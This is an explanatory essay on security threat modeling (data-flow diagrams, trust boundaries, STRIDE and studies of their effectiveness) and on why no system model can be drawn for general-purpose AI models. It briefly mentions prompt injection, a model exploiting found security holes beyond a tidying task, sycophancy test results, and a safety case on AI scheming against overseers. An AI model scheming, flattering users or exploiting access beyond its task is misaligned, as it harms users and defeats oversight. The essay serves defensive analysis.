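# Data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and the missing system model for general-purpose AI

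## The basic terms of system diagrams and general-purpose models

Threat modeling is a practice in security engineering: the people responsible for a piece of software study a description of it and work out how someone could attack it, ideally before they have finished building it. The description is usually a drawing. A data-flow diagram shows the software's parts and the data that moves between them. Its security version also shows the lines where trust changes, so that whatever crosses them needs checking. A description of this kind, drawn or written, is a system model. (The word "model" here has nothing to do with AI models.)

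The method is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many different products. An engineer reviewing a payroll program can draw it, but an assessor examining a new general-purpose model before its release cannot draw the systems that will use it, because most do not exist yet and strangers will build them. Their concerns often differ too. The engineer wants to know how someone could attack the payroll program, while the assessor may want to know how someone could use the model to harm the rest of the world.

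### The four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sorts the work under four questions:

1. What are we working on? Here the team describes the product or feature at hand.
2. What can go wrong? This is the search for threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else.
4. Did we do a good job? The team looks back at whether the exercise found what it should have and was worth the time.

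Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier ran threat modeling for Microsoft's development process, arrived at this wording between 2006 and 2014 and would like people to stop rephrasing it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, still differs from it, with a question about whether we did a "good enough" job.

A data-flow diagram is one way to answer the first question. Shostack points out that people also use state machines, message sequence diagrams and odd mixtures of all of these, and that data-flow diagrams existed before threat modeling did. Microsoft's *Threat modeling then and now*, a blog post by one of the company's engineers, puts more weight on them and calls them the heart of a good threat model.

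In practice, drawing the system comes early and takes a good share of the effort. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) examines 20 projects that the Belgian firm Toreon carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Every project followed the same order: agree on the scope, draw the system, then check the drawing for threats. The paper breaks down the hours for only one project, in which Toreon's experts spent 15 of 45 hours on the system model and 16 on finding and ranking threats.

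In the first question, Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" suggests that the team must analyze the whole product, including parts it finished long ago. The word "we" also limits the job. The team that makes a phone app draws the app, and the team that runs the server behind it draws the server. Each deals with the threats to its own part, though ideally the two teams also look for threats to the whole. The question therefore presupposes a team with a definite thing to analyze and some power to change it.

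### The parts of the diagram

Data-flow diagrams are older than their use in security. Larry Constantine, an early theorist of software design, introduced them in 1967, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Larry L. Constantine*. Tom DeMarco popularized them in the 1970s as part of structured analysis, which specifies software with layered diagrams instead of long narrative documents. DeMarco's *Structured Analysis* (2002) traces the idea to a telephone-switch project at Bell Labs in the 1960s, where programmers found a colleague's network drawing more useful than the official specifications.

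Microsoft first wrote down a threat modeling method in 1999. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, a 2008 workshop paper, gives two reasons for the company's choice of data-flow diagrams: they are easy to understand, and they follow data, which is what a great many software attacks involve. (DeMarco, for what it's worth, had by then cooled on the notation for business software and described data flow as one essential view among several.)

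DeMarco's version of the data-flow diagram has four elements, and Microsoft's security teams added the trust boundary as a fifth. The examples in the table come from an imaginary public library that lets readers renew their loans online.

| Element | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person or system outside your control | The reader at home |
| Process | Circle | Code that takes in data and does something with it | The program that handles renewals |
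| Data store | Two parallel lines | Data at rest | The database of loans |
| Data flow | One-way arrow | Data on its way from one element to another | The renewal request, with the reader's card number |
| Trust boundary | Dotted line | A place where the level of trust or privilege changes | The line between the public internet and the library's server |

The first four elements are fairly mechanical, but the trust boundary takes judgment. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article for developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call it perhaps the most subjective of all. Whether you trust someone depends on the purpose. They write that you might trust your dentist to work on your teeth but probably not to change your spark plugs.

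Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* applies the idea to software: a boundary exists wherever one component does not trust the component on the other side. There is always one between elements that run at different privilege levels, and sometimes one between elements at the same level. In the library's case, the renewal program has to check that the card number is genuine and that the request is well formed, because anyone on the internet could have sent it. (Engineers use the dotted line in several conflicting ways, which causes trouble once they start deriving threats from it.)

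Hernan and colleagues also offer some rules for checking whether a diagram makes sense. Data has to come from somewhere and be used by someone, so each data store needs a writer and a reader. Data also can't move from a user to a disk by itself, so there has to be a process in between. Their worked example is a system that collects accounting files from a company's sales force. The first diagram shows each salesperson's accounting program, files and sending process in some detail. The better version replaces these with plain external entities, drawn as rectangles, because an attacker on the client side can do anything and need not use the company's software. The engineer therefore doesn't assume that anything beyond the trust boundary will behave well.

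A process, drawn as a circle, can be expanded into its own diagram. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, give the example of a hospital information system that receives data from physicians and synchronizes it with a cloud service. The top-level diagram shows the hospital's system as one process. An analyst who needs more detail can expand that process into a second diagram, with its subsystems and the flows between them, and leave the rest as it is. They add that the drawing session is itself useful because it gets everyone in the room to agree on the scope of the system. Shostack says a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150 elements.

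Minesweeper, the game that shipped with Windows, is a very small real example. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) shows its diagram, which has a game process, a file for the saved game and a file for the settings, with the user and a Windows graphics library around them. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr compared the diagram with the compiled program and found that the diagram left out two entry points: the registry, where Windows keeps configuration settings, and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls. If the diagram of such a small program can be wrong, so can most others. They found the omissions because they had a finished program to compare the diagram with.

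### Models, systems and deployments

An assessor of AI must first establish what they are assessing. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that, for today's neural networks, the model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and the architecture they fit into. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They saw a need for a new definition because the boundary between the two was persistently unclear.

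The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review that the UK government commissioned, uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The distinction between a system and its underlying model can affect criminal liability. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer and not the underlying model, because it found that the system's own components had elicited the behavior.

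On a data-flow diagram, a model alone would be a single circle. The rest of the diagram has to come from a deployment, which is a particular system that runs the model, with its own users, data, tools and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "deployment" for the act of making such a system available, and "release" for giving others access to the model itself, as a download or through a programming interface. After a release, the people who choose the users, data and tools may never have met the people who trained the model. For instance, one company might build a customer service chatbot on another company's model.

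Ordinary software has a mild form of the same problem. Shostack notes that makers of widely deployed packaged software find it hard to estimate who will attack it, because different customers face different threats. But the makers still know what their product does and can diagram it.

Some deployments are agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools so that their outputs become actions. An agent can search the web, read what it finds, write and run code, look at the result and decide what to do next. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. An agent's diagram usually has more arrows than a chatbot's, and some of those arrows lead to important resources, such as a bank account or a company's source code.

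### Capability, propensity and affordance

Three more terms describe what a model might do. A capability is something a model can do when a competent person prompts it and equips it properly. A propensity is something the model tends to do. An affordance is something the model's surroundings let it do, through tools, computing power, access or freedom to act without approval.

The ability to find security holes in other people's software is a capability. Whether a model looks for them when a user has only asked it to tidy up some code is a matter of propensity. The model's affordances determine what it can do with the holes it finds. It can break in through them if it has a network connection, an account on a company's servers and nobody approving each step, but in a bare chat window it can only describe them.

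Of these, only affordances would show up properly on a data-flow diagram. A tool is a process or an external entity, and access to a database is an arrow. Capabilities and propensities are internal to the model, which is drawn as a circle, and the notation has no symbol for what is inside. The diagram also leaves out the internals of conventional programs, but engineers wrote that code for a purpose and can read it.

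The terms overlap somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the components developers put around a model can enhance its capability. An assessor who tests a model with poor tools may therefore underrate what it can do with good ones, so every capability test involves some guess about the tools the model will later have.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security engineers and AI researchers often mean different things by "threat model". In security, a threat model is an analysis of attacks on a system. Yskout and colleagues describe threat modeling as finding and analyzing threats "in the context of a specific system". In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) use the term in this traditional sense for applications that contain language models. They start with a data-flow diagram and can then apply STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types. The result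 is a list of threats and countermeasures for a given application.

Even within security, "threat model" has never had a single meaning. Shostack observed that "what's your threat model?" is a question about requirements, while "can I see your threat model analysis?" is about a design. He also observed that "threat" can mean either the attacker or what might go wrong.

In much writing about AI, a threat model is an account of how a model could lead to harm. A typical one describes a person with little training in biology who gets patient, step-by-step help from a chatbot and ends up with a dangerous pathogen. In this scenario, nobody attacks the chatbot, its servers are secure, its users are who they say they are, and no data leaks. An engineer could diagram the whole deployment and fix every weakness in it without making the scenario any less plausible.

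The term a writer uses does not always show which sense they mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists threat modeling "to identify vulnerabilities" among its recommendations for managing AI risk, in a passage quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The phrase comes from security engineering, but the report is largely about the harm AI could do to others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models uses the term "risk modelling" instead.

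Some events belong in both kinds of account. If a thief copies a model's parameters from the developer's servers, the theft is an attack on a system, and a decent diagram of those servers might have exposed the weak point. But what the thief can then do with the model depends on its capabilities and the tools the thief connects to it, which the diagram doesn't show.

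## How a diagram becomes a list of threats, and how well that works

Microsoft had the six STRIDE threat types before it had a good way of using them. At first, a team would hold a big meeting, go through the pieces of its diagram and ask what the spoofing threat to each one was, then the tampering threat, and so on. *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 post by Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman, describes this as ad hoc. The engineers later noticed that some threat types apply only to certain kinds of element, and built a procedure called STRIDE-per-element on that observation. Before then, Microsoft had asked its teams to brainstorm, and Shostack reported in *STRIDE chart* (2007) that brainstorming worked a lot better with some structure.

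### A clinic's booking site

Imagine a clinic that lets patients book appointments online and texts them a reminder the day before. The first step is to draw the system. There are two external entities, the patient and the company that delivers the text messages. The clinic runs three processes: a booking program, a reminder program that writes the messages, and a sending program that passes them to the text-message company. It also has two data stores, a database of appointments and a queue of messages waiting to go out. Eight data flows connect all this:

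1. The patient sends the booking program a request, with a name, date of birth, phone number and reason for the visit.
2. The booking program sends the patient a list of free times or a confirmation.
3. The booking program writes new bookings to the appointments database.
4. The booking program gets the times already taken from the database.
5. The reminder program gets tomorrow's appointments from the database.
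6. The reminder program puts finished messages in the queue.
7. The sending program takes messages from the queue.
8. The sending program gives each message and phone number to the text-message company.

The diagram has no arrow from the text-message company to the patient, although the text does get there. Both are external entities, and Sion's doctoral dissertation, *Automated Threat Analysis for Security and Privacy* (2020), explains that traffic between two external entities is out of scope. The clinic has no control over that traffic. The diagram also has no arrow directly from the database to the queue, because data needs a process to move it.

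The second step is to mark the trust boundaries. Here a single dotted line around the clinic's own computers is enough. Three arrows cross it: the patient's request, the reply, and the messages to the text-message company.

Next, the team asks which threats apply to each element. These are the six types, with the security property that each one violates:

| Threat type | Property | Example at the clinic |
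|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger cancels a patient's appointment by giving the patient's name and date of birth |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes appointment times in the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A patient who missed an appointment denies having booked it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the reasons for people's visits |
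| Denial of service | Availability | A script books every free slot for the next three months |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A visitor to the site gets the server to run commands |

The team doesn't have to ask about all six types for every element. Hernan and colleagues give a table showing which types go with which elements, and the right-hand columns below apply it to the clinic.

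| Element | Threat types that apply | Types per element | Elements at the clinic | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Process | All six | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | | | 15 | 52 |

Microsoft's Osterman explains some of these choices. Elevation of privilege doesn't apply to a data store, which just holds data and has no privileges. An external entity may be a human being, so it makes little sense to ask about tampering with it, but people can certainly impersonate a human being, and human beings can deny what they did. Osterman also counts repudiation as a threat to data stores, because logs are the usual defense against false denials and an attacker might flood a log to hide something.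 That would bring the clinic to 54 questions. (The version of the table in Sion's dissertation, which comes from Shostack's 2014 textbook, has a question mark in that cell.)

Many of the questions take only a moment to answer. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a tiny diagram yields at least 18 threats, most of which don't matter. For instance, impersonating a caller doesn't matter if the component treats all its callers alike. At the clinic, the team would probably spend a while on the patient's request, which carries medical details over the internet, and much less on the arrow from the database to the reminder program.

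Whether to analyze the data flows inside a trust boundary is a matter of taste. Hernan and colleagues imagine a theorist who would skip them because everything inside is trusted, and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathize with both and would put more of their effort into the exposed flows. But they also point out that whoever drew the diagram may have wrongly assumed that the database is on the same machine as the program that writes to it. If the two are on different machines, the flow between them may be as exposed as any other.

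Questions such as "Can someone tamper with this message?" are also too general to show how an attack would work. Microsoft's engineers therefore used threat trees, which break a threat type down into more specific attacks for each kind of element. When Hernan and colleagues applied one to their sales-force example, the first item under tampering with a data flow was replay, which means sending a valid message again. They had not identified this attack earlier in their analysis. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could use it to submit the same sales twice.

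Finally, the team records each threat and what it will do about it. The type of threat helps the team choose a response. Spoofing calls for better authentication, and information disclosure often calls for encryption. To stop strangers from canceling appointments, the clinic could text a code to the patient's phone and ask for it before canceling. This fix adds an arrow from the booking program to the message queue, and the team has to ask three more questions about that arrow. The team repeats the process until it can accept the threats that remain. For example, the clinic may well accept that a few patients will miss their reminders if the queue fails.

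A team can also go through the diagram by interaction, taking each data flow together with its sender and receiver. According to Sion, this is more work but leads to more specific threats. The choice may not matter much. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which teams that worked by interaction did somewhat better than teams that worked by element, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

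### What a team gets from the drawing

The diagram gives the clinic's team a scope and a list of entry points. The patient's phone and the text-message company's network are outside the line, so the team doesn't analyze them. Abi-Antoun and colleagues describe the method's premise, which is that an adversary can't attack a system without some way to send it data or otherwise interact with it. Only one arrow on the clinic's diagram comes in from outside, the patient's request, so most of the checking belongs in the booking program.

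The list of questions is also finite, and the team can divide it up. Hernan and colleagues suggest giving parts of it to specialists, such as having the networking people look into information disclosure on the network flows. At the clinic, whoever wrote the booking program would take its six questions, and whoever manages the contract with the text-message company would take the ones about that company. Every element has someone who can answer for it and change it. Microsoft's Osterman adds that everyone on a development team there takes part, because they know their own feature best, and that people can produce competent threat models with fairly little training.

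The team can tell it has finished the list once it has an answer to all 52 questions, but it may still have missed threats. Mbaka and Tuma complain that threat analysis lacks a "definition of done" and offers no guarantee of completeness, so practitioners keep going back over the material to reassure themselves. Hernan and colleagues admit they can't show that parts which each resist spoofing will still resist it when connected, and in their experience threats often appear only when people join systems into larger ones. Joining systems tends to break the assumptions behind each of them, as when a company puts on the internet a program that wasn't designed for it.

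An element-by-element list is particularly weak on attacks that run through several elements. Sion's example is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves code on a website and the code later runs in another visitor's browser. An analyst has to follow a path through the system to spot it. Similarly, someone could book an appointment at the clinic with a stranger's phone number and type "your bill is overdue" and a link in the name field. The next day the stranger gets a text from the clinic with the link in it, even though every program involved has worked as intended and nobody has broken into anything.

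### How many threats teams find

Hernan and colleagues write that they found a design issue nearly every time they used STRIDE at Microsoft. That is encouraging, but it's the company's own impression. The best numbers come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen note that Microsoft had never published any figures on how well the technique works.

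They watched 57 master's students apply it over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed all or part of a newspaper publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a set of threat trees. Their diagrams had 14.3 elements on average, close to the clinic's 15. Two security experts then worked out which threats from the trees applied to the system and marked the students' reports against those threats.

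The average team reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and missed 39. About 81% of the threats teams reported were correct, but they found only 36% of the actual threats. Each correct threat took 33 minutes to find, or about twice that including the write-up. In the third year, 16 students analyzed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their diagrams were much bigger, averaging 47 elements, and they found 31% of the threats.

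In the first two years the experts judged all ten diagrams correct, so bad drawing didn't cause the missed threats. The students rated the first two steps of the procedure easy and the others of normal difficulty, and seem to have had little idea how much they had missed. The experts suspected that the number of threats to consider overwhelmed the students. If a team had applied every relevant branch of the trees to every element, it would have had 214 threats to write up on average. (To avoid this, the teams treated similar elements as one, and the experts allowed for that when counting missed threats.) Teams that spent more time didn't tend to find more threats. The best team, which found 53 threats and missed two, had the smallest diagram, with seven elements.

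The participants were students, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the 36% whether people would do better or worse without STRIDE. There is one hint that it helps. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had to write requirements for authentication and authorization, and all four neglected authentication, although the assignment mentioned it. Afterwards they thought of hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that time out, and ways for the system to prove its identity to customers. But there were only four teams, and this was their second attempt at the problem.

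Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, reports that teams found twice as many high-priority threats in the same time with eSTRIDE, a variant of STRIDE that Tuma developed with industrial partners. If most teams will miss a large share of the threats anyway, it makes sense for them to look first where the damage would be worst.

### What the notation leaves out

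The diagram itself may cause some of the trouble, though Sion and colleagues grant that it has three strengths. The notation is simple, so people can start drawing with little training and easily match threat types to its few kinds of element. An analyst can begin with a coarse drawing and add detail where needed. The diagram also isn't tied to any particular technology, so people who aren't software engineers can join in.

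Against this they set four kinds of information that an analyst needs and the diagram has no proper place for.

Data-flow diagrams leave out security concepts. They have no symbol for a countermeasure, so a diagram of the clinic looks the same whether or not the booking program checks who is making a request. Sion's dissertation points out that an analyst may then waste time on threats that someone has already dealt with.

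The trust boundary is the only security symbol in a data-flow diagram, and people use it for three different things. Some draw it where the level of trust or privilege changes, some to show where they assume the attacker can't reach, and some to show which parts run together, for example on the same local network. Sion and colleagues find more than one of these uses in their own hospital diagram. The lines around the hospital and around the cloud service show where the software runs, while a smaller line inside the cloud service marks a change of privilege. The cloud service's outer line can also mean that the attacker is outside it, which may not be true of the hospital's line. An engineer who misreads such a line can put protections where they aren't needed.

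The diagram also says little about the data. Data appears only as a label on an arrow, so a reader can't be sure whether two arrows carry the same thing, or whether it's sensitive. More seriously, the notation makes no distinction between data that a program treats as data and data that it treats as code. The classic case is SQL injection. Many programs talk to their databases in SQL, a query language, and build each query by pasting in whatever the user typed. If a visitor to the clinic's site types a piece of SQL in the space for the name, a careless booking program will pass it on and the database will carry it out. On the diagram this is an ordinary arrow from a process to a data store. (Prompt injection, in which a language model takes text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is a more recent case of the same confusion.)

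Another gap is that the diagrams don't show levels of abstraction. Most web applications don't encrypt their own traffic. They rely on TLS, a standard protocol underneath them, and if TLS fails, so does the application's security. An analyst can write "encrypted" beside an arrow, but this doesn't show what the application depends on. The last gap is deployment information, meaning which machine each program runs on. This greatly affects where an attacker can get in, but a diagram can show it only with yet another dotted line.

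At best, somebody writes all this down in notes next to the drawing; at worst, only the people at the meeting know it, and they will forget it or remember it differently. Sion and colleagues would like a dedicated modeling language for threat analysis, though they admit that it would be harder to get people to use a richer language.

Shostack replied in a *Threat Model Thursday* post on his blog, Shostack + Friends. He recommends the four-page paper but objects to its title, which asks whether data-flow diagrams are "enough", because no single standard of enough could suit everyone. The objection seems fair, and Sion and colleagues partly concede it when they say that an informal drawing will do for some systems.

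Shostack adds a fourth meaning to the three, in which a trust boundary is where some control separates two parties. He gives the example of two clients that use the same server but don't trust each other. The boundary between them matters to the clients, and may or may not matter to the server. He ends by asking readers what a trust boundary means to them, which suggests that the term was still unsettled after two decades of use.

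The two sides later worked together, with Shostack and Sion both co-writing *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020). Their rule is that the diagram should get no more complicated than it already is, and that the missing context should come from other documents, such as descriptions of the users and their tasks. They tried this on software for controlling a water company's remote stations. Their tool combined the diagram with a description of an overworked technician and flagged the data the technician enters as a possible source of error, which nobody could have seen from the diagram alone. However, somebody has to write and maintain those other documents, and small teams may not have the time.

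Other researchers have continued to extend the notation. Tuma found that a program can look for design flaws if the diagram also records data types and security measures. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) presents a version for internet-connected devices and a study in which 46 students looked for threats to an imaginary smart device.

### Whether a diagram helps people analyze a system

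Two experiments have tested what difference a diagram makes, and at first sight they disagree.

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, gave 24 master's students in Hamburg six questions about each of two open-source applications made up of many small services that communicate with each other. The questions included which services a given service connects to, whether it encrypts those connections, and which service handles authorization. Every student worked once with a diagram and once without, in sessions a week apart, and always had the source code and a short description. They averaged 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0025). They took about 35 minutes either way.

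The biggest gain was on the question about connections, where the average score doubled. Students with the diagram had to find the right circle and follow the arrows, instead of recognizing three different ways of making a connection in Java code. However, they were no better at pointing to the lines of code that proved their answers unless they regularly used the diagram's links to the code.

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and made-up threats and asked them which were real. When the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between the parts of a system in order, the data-flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they did, although they still thought it was useful.

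Both results can be true because the experiments differed in their tasks and diagrams. Schneider and colleagues asked for facts that were on the diagram and that participants would otherwise have had to find in unfamiliar code. Their diagrams were also unusually detailed. A tool had extracted them from the code and added notes on properties such as encryption and authorization, which cover much of what Sion and colleagues say an ordinary diagram lacks. The students in the later experiment had to judge whether an attack would work, and they already had one picture of the system, so a second may have added little.

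That judgment often depends on something no ordinary data-flow diagram shows. Mbaka and Tuma give an example from a related study, in which an attacker with no account submits malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They count this as a made-up threat because GitHub lets a project's owners set rules that block such changes. A diagram would include an arrow for the submission but not the rules, so the threat would seem plausible to anyone who didn't know about them.

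So a diagram probably helps people find their way around an unfamiliar system, but there is much less reason to think it helps them tell real attacks from imaginary ones. Neither experiment tested Microsoft's main intended use, in which a team draws its own design and looks for threats before writing the code.

### Diagrams that do not match the code

All of this assumes that the diagram is right. Microsoft's Osterman says that the threats to a design don't change as long as the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. Suppose that, a month after the analysis, someone at the clinic writes a small program that copies the appointments to a spreadsheet every night. This adds a process, a data store and two data flows, which would add 15 questions. Nobody asks them, because the diagram still shows the old system and the team has ticked off all 52 of the original questions.

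The two entry points missing from Minesweeper's diagram were an omission of this kind. Abi-Antoun and colleagues distinguish the as-designed diagram, which shows how its author thinks the system works, from the as-built diagram, which shows how it actually works. Microsoft developers quite often sketched their diagrams during the security review itself. One large Microsoft project had more than 1,400 finished diagrams, far too many to check by hand.

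Their tool builds the as-built diagram from the compiled program by applying a set of rules to the Windows functions the program calls. If the program calls a function that reads or changes the registry, for example, the tool adds the registry to the diagram as a data store. It then compares this diagram with the drawn one and marks each part as present in both, only in the program, or only in the drawing. The tool can't always determine which way the data flows, and people have to write extra rules for each application to get more detailed diagrams.

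Tuma and colleagues took a similar approach with source code. They found that the key is to map each element of the design to the code that implements it, so that a program can compare the real data flows with the intended ones. Making this mapping by hand is laborious, so their tool suggests matches. Schneider and colleagues avoided the problem by extracting their diagrams from the code. But these methods only work once there is code to read, and the point of drawing the system early was to find flaws before anyone had written the code.

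## Why the diagram cannot be drawn for a general-purpose model

A team that diagrams its software too early can correct the diagram once the code exists. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this before release, because other people will build most of the systems that the diagram would have to show. This is the usual explanation for the missing diagram, but even an assessor with a complete list of deployments would still have to deal with harm that happens outside all of them, and with a component that nobody has specified.

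### An open set of deployments

Engineers who build self-driving cars write down the conditions under which the car should work properly, such as highways in clear weather. This statement, called an operational design domain, limits the hazards that an assessor has to consider. General-purpose models came with no such statement. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concluded that this made it "intractable" to evaluate their risk, because they had too many applications, each with its own risks.

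Khlaaf's comparison is with aviation. Regulators approve a particular design of aircraft against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every use. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to insist on solving the general problem first, and would assess each use of a model within stated limits instead. (Regulators do certify engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them, which looks closer to the position of a model. But an engine comes with limits on things like temperature and speed, and the aircraft's designer has to respect them.)

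Suppose a developer offers 20 optional tools with a model, such as web search and email, and each customer can turn each one on or off. That allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sets of tools. At an hour per set, one analyst working 2,000 hours a year would need about 524 years to go through them. Adding five kinds of user and four kinds of data would raise the number of combinations to 20,971,520, and a twenty-first tool would double that.

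The harder problem in drawing the diagram is that nobody has a complete list of the tools a model will be connected to. Customers connect tools they wrote themselves, sometimes long after the release. The number of configurations is a smaller problem. A word processor with 20 on/off settings has about a million configurations, as many as a model with 20 optional tools, but its makers can still threat-model it. Most of the settings don't interact, so the makers can check them one at a time or, at worst, check the 190 possible pairs. With a model, the combinations matter, and customers can create new ones. For example, a model that can read someone's private email but has no way to send anything out becomes able to leak that email once somebody adds a tool that posts to websites.

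Published figures give a rough idea of how widely people build on these models. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that more than two million businesses use its products, according to The Yeshiva World's *OpenAI Says Its Products Now Reach More Than 1 Billion Active Users*, though many of these presumably just pay for ChatGPT. There are better counts for open models, which anyone can download and change. Alibaba says its Qwen family of more than 460 models has over 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counts 151,448, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. The site also found that 180 to 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research. A Hugging Face table with a somewhat lower total traces the derivatives to 271 original models, or about 500 each. About 70% are adapters,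 which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves.

None of these figures counts deployments. A derivative may run in many products or none, and a product that uses an unmodified model won't appear in the table. But the figures do show how little a developer can foresee. Qwen's share of newly modified open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Anyone who assessed an early Qwen model by its uses at the time would have badly underestimated how much people would later build on Qwen models.

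### The same model with different tools

In practice, the effect of tools on what a model can do ranges from almost nothing to very large. If tools made no difference, testing the model once would be enough, even with a million possible tool sets.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three kinds of scaffolding on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, while the other two have it plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, or by 28 when Starace left out attempts that a software fault had spoiled. GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. With the spoiled attempts left out, the strongest of the three Anthropic models depended most on its scaffolding,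 although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend on it least. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others, so the results don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the planning. A customer can change both, so this hardly matters to a threat modeler.

The choice of scaffold can matter much less on programming tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 642 real programming problems under three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. It had more effect on the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) used. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved problem under one scaffold as under another.

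The scores were probably close because every scaffold gave the model a command line, which can do most of what the other tools do, and because most scores were above 90%, which left little room for improvement. But on the 51 hardest problems, Inkling solved 21 under one scaffold and 32 under another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the original version of the benchmark, the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one scaffold and 55.4% under another.

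Scaffolding can also change which model scores higher. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) rated, from 0 to 1, how reliably the rankings from 22 benchmarks would hold up in repeat tests with similar tasks and scaffolds. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

Adding more test questions doesn't solve this. With an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

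V / (V + F/k)

where V is the lasting variation between models, F is the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and k is the number of scaffolds. If V and F are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. With ten scaffolds the limit rises to about 0.91. On one of the two leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues used, every benchmark had only two or three.

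These studies all measure ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then under three scaffolds. On average the scaffold mattered very little, explaining 0.5% of the variation, but some individual effects were large. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and merged the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. The splitting step had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Nobody could have predicted either result from the model's score without a scaffold, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

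This is a problem for the notation as well as for the tester. An analyst can expand one circle of a data-flow diagram without changing the rest because the program inside does the same job whatever happens elsewhere, but what a language model does depends on the arrows attached to its circle.

Anyone who makes a claim about a model has to explain what they count as part of it, and developers don't always do this. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) to show that its AI lacked the ability to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found no system model in it. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails. They also lacked details of which teams would use the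 AI and for what. The safety case covered use inside the company, so Google DeepMind could presumably have drawn the data-flow diagram.

### Harm outside the diagram

Even a diagram of every deployment would reveal only ways to attack those deployments. An assessor who fears that the model will help its users attack other people needs a list of those attacks instead.

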